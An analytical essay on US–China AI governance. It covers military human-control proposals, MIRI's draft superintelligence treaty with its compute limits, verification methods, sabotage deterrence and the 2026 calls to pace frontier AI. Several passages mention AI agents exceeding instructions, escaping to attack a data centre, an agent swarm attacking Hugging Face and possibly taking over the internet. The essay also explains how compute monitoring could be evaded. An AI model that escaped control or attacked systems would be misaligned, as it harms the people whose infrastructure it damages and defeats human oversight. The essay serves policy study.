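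Chinese experts point to Washington's own language, such as the American AI plan's aim of "winning the AI race", which Xiao of Tsinghua University's security centre cites in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao also lists the export controls, investment screening and company blacklists that the United States has justified by an ever broader idea of national security. Beijing regards many of these measures as attempts to preserve American dominance, and argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. A Chinese official who believes this will suspect that a request for information about China's models is meant to reveal how far behind they are.

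American officials have their own reasons for suspicion. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of technology. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. When China's defence ministry called for human control in March, it was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so its statement of policy was also a criticism of a rival. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" and has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

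Some of this suspicion is accurate. Bessent says openly that American laboratories must keep their lead, so Chinese officials have good reason to conclude that the chip rules are meant to hold China back. Better explanations cannot remove this conflict of interest, but dialogue could still correct mistakes about particular events, such as the belief that an accident in Chengdu was an attack.

Even when the two governments use the same terms, they can mean different things. The phrase "human control", for example, does not specify which people should have control. Lonergan notes that China judges the security risks of AI partly by the danger to its political system and the Communist Party. When Xi proposes that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, he might include uses by dissidents that an American government would defend as free speech.

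### What a specific military promise would say

In September, before the Washington summit, the American scholar Sisson and the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published paired proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

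Sisson proposes that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protecting infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, agreeing on what "meaningful human control" requires, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents.

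Both proposals are much more precise than Bessent's sentence. They name an action, a type of target and, in Sisson's case, who must decide. A Pentagon lawyer could turn Sisson's rule into an order to the officers who run cyber operations, but could not do the same with a rule that humans should be "involved" in something "major". Both governments also have good reason to want such rules. An AI system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and the country under attack might have only minutes to guess whether its rival had ordered the strike.

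The word "initiate" is a weak point. An officer could approve a six-month campaign against "strategically important infrastructure" and let an agent choose the networks, methods and timing, and a human would still have initiated the campaign. The drone over farmland raised the same problem, but a cyber agent could act on thousands of networks under a single approval. The two countries could reduce the problem by requiring a separate approval for each target, but the agents would then lose the speed that makes them attractive.

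It may also be hard to tell which targets the rule protects. Some American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also help troops in conventional wars, and an army's ordinary communications network may carry nuclear orders in an emergency. An agent that broke into such a network might not detect its nuclear role. The two governments could exchange lists of protected systems, but neither is likely to hand over a complete list because it could also guide an attacker.

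Sisson's rule governs only who may order an attack. In 2023 and 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of American power, water and communications companies to prepare for a possible war, which Beijing denied. If people directed that operation, the rule would have permitted it. Jiang's protection for infrastructure could go further if it meant that nobody should attack those systems. Both countries would then give up options that their armed forces probably value.

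The nuclear part would be easier to keep. Neither government gains much by letting software attack the other's nuclear command without orders, since the likely result is an unintended nuclear crisis. Like the promise made in Lima, it would need very little checking. Limits on automatic defences would be harder to keep and need more checking. Jiang gives the example of a defensive program that responds to suspicious activity. The other side mistakes the response for an attack and answers it before anyone understands what has happened. But a government that required human approval for every such response might lose its network while waiting for that approval. It would have good reason to cheat, or to exempt the response by defining it as defence.

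Even the scholars have been slow to agree on definitions. In 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams published parallel lists of terms, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, so that each side could see what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) has since grown by ten entries, most recently in January 2026.

Jiang asks the US and Chinese governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", but he writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers still need to study how armies use AI before anyone can define the term in practice.

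The two governments also divide responsibility for AI differently, which affects who would negotiate. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. Washington spreads the subject across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the Treasury leads the dialogue with China. Negotiating a rule about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would require the officers who run those operations to take part. Such a rule may fit better in the memorandum on crisis communication that the two armed forces promised in September than in the Treasury-led dialogue, though Beijing has often cut military contacts first when relations worsened.

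## Proposals for a treaty limiting frontier AI

A rule about who may order a cyberattack would leave both countries free to build ever more capable AI agents. Some researchers want governments to agree on how powerful the models may become. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote an unusually detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty.

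### What the draft would ban

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want nobody to build it until researchers have solved the safety problems, which they think could take decades. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use:

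| Activity or equipment | Rule |
|---|---|
| A training run of up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval on site and monitoring |
| A run above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| A cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Registration within 120 days and a monitored site |

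Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register. The ban would start well below the amount of computing that companies already use to train models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the draft's limit. Existing and proposed national rules for large models begin at around 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit. People could keep using existing models but could not improve them much.

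Under the treaty, a group of Brazilian hospitals that wanted to train a medical model with 10²³ operations would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to approve the run in writing, at the data centre. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medicine, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto them.

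The United States and China would control the treaty through an Executive Council, which other countries could join only if both agreed. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. Membership would let them own large clusters and buy AI chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. Taiwan is a difficult case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement, like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

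### Inspection, force and military computing

Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. If a member suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, however. As long as the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have used the UN veto that Baruch wanted to remove to block penalties. Under the draft, both countries would also run their own checks with spies and satellites, which would partly make up for blocked inspections.

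If a country broke the rules, the others would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain the attack publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Members would promise not to treat such attacks as provocation. A nuclear-armed government seems unlikely to keep that promise after foreign missiles had hit its territory.

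A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. It could still face attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are strict because of North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but governments will be more reluctant to join a treaty if leaving means losing the use of their large chip clusters.

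The draft has no exemption for defence, unlike the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act. An army or intelligence agency with more than 16 H100s would have to declare them. The most sensitive sites could have automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that armies may want no monitoring at all, and that special treatment for some sites could make the treaty look unfair.

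The proposals also include a gradual route, in which Washington and Beijing would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs beforehand. Limits would come only in the third stage. The early steps resemble what American and Chinese scholars already discuss, but moving from announcing a training run to cancelling it would be a far larger step than any before it.

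### Why the number of chips matters

An illustration shows how the limit on operations and the limit on chips work together. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Then

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Performing 10²⁴ operations takes about 7 hours on 100,000 chips and about 5 years on 16. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, which cuts the 5 years to 2.

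The treaty could therefore leave owners of 16 chips unmonitored, but large data centres would need constant monitoring. A monthly inspection could miss a banned run completed overnight. A violator might also link small clusters. A hundred sets of 16 chips in different buildings could finish a banned run in 18 days if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency. The draft counts linked chips as one cluster for this reason, and would restrict research into training across scattered sites.

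Better algorithms weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about a twenty-seventh as many, and the 16 chips in the illustration could train it in 67 days. After a little more than four years, it would need only 10²², which anyone could use without telling the authorities. A violator who waited 18 months for better methods and then trained for 11 months would finish in half the time it would take if they started immediately.

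Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of ordinary improvement, according to the same research.

The technical body could lower the limits. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately, but that change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to it. If the limits kept falling, they would eventually cover ordinary home computers, so the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

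Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they accept this one because they see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Even so, this is probably the hardest part of the plan to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a quite different way of building AI, and their work could not be detected by satellite.

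### Checking what the chips are doing

Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat of a very large data centre. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They also think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone would not give a full count.

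Finding a data centre does not show what it computes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that the work an owner declares is the work the chips did, and that no other large-scale work took place, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six methods, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

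| Method | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems and distrust of suppliers |
| Network taps | A device both sides have vetted reads the data passing between chips | Designing the device and proving it secure |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether declared work explains all the computing | Errors in the estimate and ways to fake the work |
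| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal cheating | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Suppose a data centre's operator declares that its chips spent a month answering customers' questions. Inspectors can roughly estimate the total computing done from power meters. A separate computer that both sides trust then repeats a random sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If the declared work accounts for only 80 per cent of the total, the inspectors ask about the rest. As with plutonium accounting, small percentage errors matter at large sites. An error of 1 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips would hide the work of 1,000 chips, which in this example could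 perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

Baker and colleagues think governments could, with relatively little preparation, use the three methods that rely on people. The three technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and Baker and colleagues don't say when that might happen. Their methods are also meant for thousands of chips running for months, while the MIRI draft is meant to control clusters of as few as 17. Even if their research programme succeeded completely, controlling the smaller clusters would still depend mostly on police work.

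Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on computing in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is fairly robust because they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. One version of their plan would put simple checking devices in data centres and build one data centre that all sides had inspected. This inspected centre would examine secret computations and report only whether they followed the rules. Harack (2026) again argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

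This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security for data centres, but much less for weapons. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years. A limit on training frontier models may therefore be easier to check than a rule about what a drone does, even though it sounds more ambitious.

The MIRI draft cites an estimate that secure controls inside chips will take two to five years to develop, but it would require governments to register their clusters within four months. Until the controls existed, inspectors would have to stay on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that nobody could monitor.

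### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang also fear a rush to build superintelligence, but they would prevent it without waiting for a treaty. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter major powers from trying. If one country seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could disrupt the training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre.

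The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. It is attractive because it needs no signatures, inspectors or trust.

But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to act before the rival had finished, relying on intelligence about work inside a guarded building. There is also no agreed threshold for action. If a state set its threshold too low, it might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and if it set it too high, it might act too late.

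Sabotage might also achieve little. A company can store copies of a half-trained model in several places and resume after an attack, so the attacker would have to strike repeatedly. Governments that expect sabotage have a reason to hide and harden their data centres, which would leave rivals with worse intelligence about them. A victim with nuclear weapons might respond with more than a cyberattack. And if an AI agent escaped and damaged a rival's data centre, the rival could mistake the accident for a first attack.

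Like mutual sabotage, the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on force in the end. One reason they want chips kept in a few known places is that other countries could disable them more easily. The main difference is that, before any attack, a suspicious government under the treaty would have registers, monitors and a procedure for asking questions, while under mutual sabotage it would have only its own guesses. Fear of sabotage might still help the treaty if a government decided that inspections would be less disruptive.

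### The calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if they had to, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country would slow down alone. Scher and colleagues had earlier estimated that if the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

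The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but their agreement was limited. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collected some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he would still rather have a plan than panic.

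In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sped up progress since about the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

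His account also exposes a gap in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to speed up AI research much, so a treaty could focus on training new ones. If Amodei is right, running companies' existing models could help produce better ones. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder to check. The danger Amodei warns of could also arrive years before the verification tools that Harack and colleagues describe.

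President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The "joint guardrails" he mentioned after Shenzhen in November may mark a change of tone, but nobody has said they would affect the pace of development. The Chinese government does not seem to have publicly answered the letter or the essay. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, but that does not settle how fast it should advance. Beijing has little reason to welcome Amodei's plan, which includes strict limits on chip exports and a promise to preserve the American lead.

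Some American critics share Trump's objection. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, from the partisan newsletter Dossier, argues that a deal with China would be impossible to verify and so would slow only the United States. This is partly right today, because nobody has yet shown that the verification methods Baker's and Harack's teams propose would work against a determined government.

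Lifland and colleagues answer the fear of China differently. They think the United States could begin with limits at home, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy or steal if those models improved more slowly. Limits at home would slow Chinese companies less if those companies now depend mainly on their own research.

Other critics dislike Amodei's reliance on the industry. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the appeal but suspects it is meant to forestall regulation, and argues that companies should not decide how much risk everyone else accepts. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, written four months after the letter, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how a government would enforce it. Diplomats could hardly open negotiations on pacing before its supporters have defined it.

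### Whether a limit on training limits national power

Trump's answer rests on the view that any safety limit on training also limits national power. This is largely true of a cap like MIRI's, because frontier models are dual-use and a government cannot cap their civilian abilities without also capping their military ones. Scher and colleagues themselves list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

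Limits on frontier AI would burden some countries more than others. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If every country faced the same ceiling on a training run, the United States would lose the most, because it could otherwise carry out the largest runs. It would still have some advantage, since it could run existing models on five times as many chips as China. A ceiling in proportion to each country's capacity would protect the American lead, but China would have little reason to accept it. Japan accepted a similar arrangement in 1922, when it agreed to three battleships for every five American ones, but it eventually abandoned the limits.

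An American government that expects to stay ahead may see no need for a treaty limiting frontier AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security around American models preserved the country's lead. Preserving that lead would address the danger from a rival, but not the danger that an American company loses control of its own model.

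Some safety rules do little to limit a country's power. Requiring developers to test their models or protect them from theft may delay them by a few weeks, and better security adds to a country's power by keeping its models out of foreign hands. A cap on training would also leave much military AI unrestricted. Baker and colleagues point out that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and a program that recognises tanks could well be trained with fewer than 10²² operations. A country could sign the MIRI treaty and still deploy drones that choose their own targets.

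More basically, supporters of a cap reply that a system nobody can control does not add to anyone's power. If superintelligence would kill Americans and Chinese alike, neither country gives up anything useful by agreeing not to build it. This argument depends on a prediction that many officials do not accept, and a government that expects to control such a system will see it as the greatest military advantage in history. Even if the prediction is right, a wide range of models falls between the draft's limit and superintelligence. Companies and armies already use models in that range, and the treaty would bar them from building better ones.
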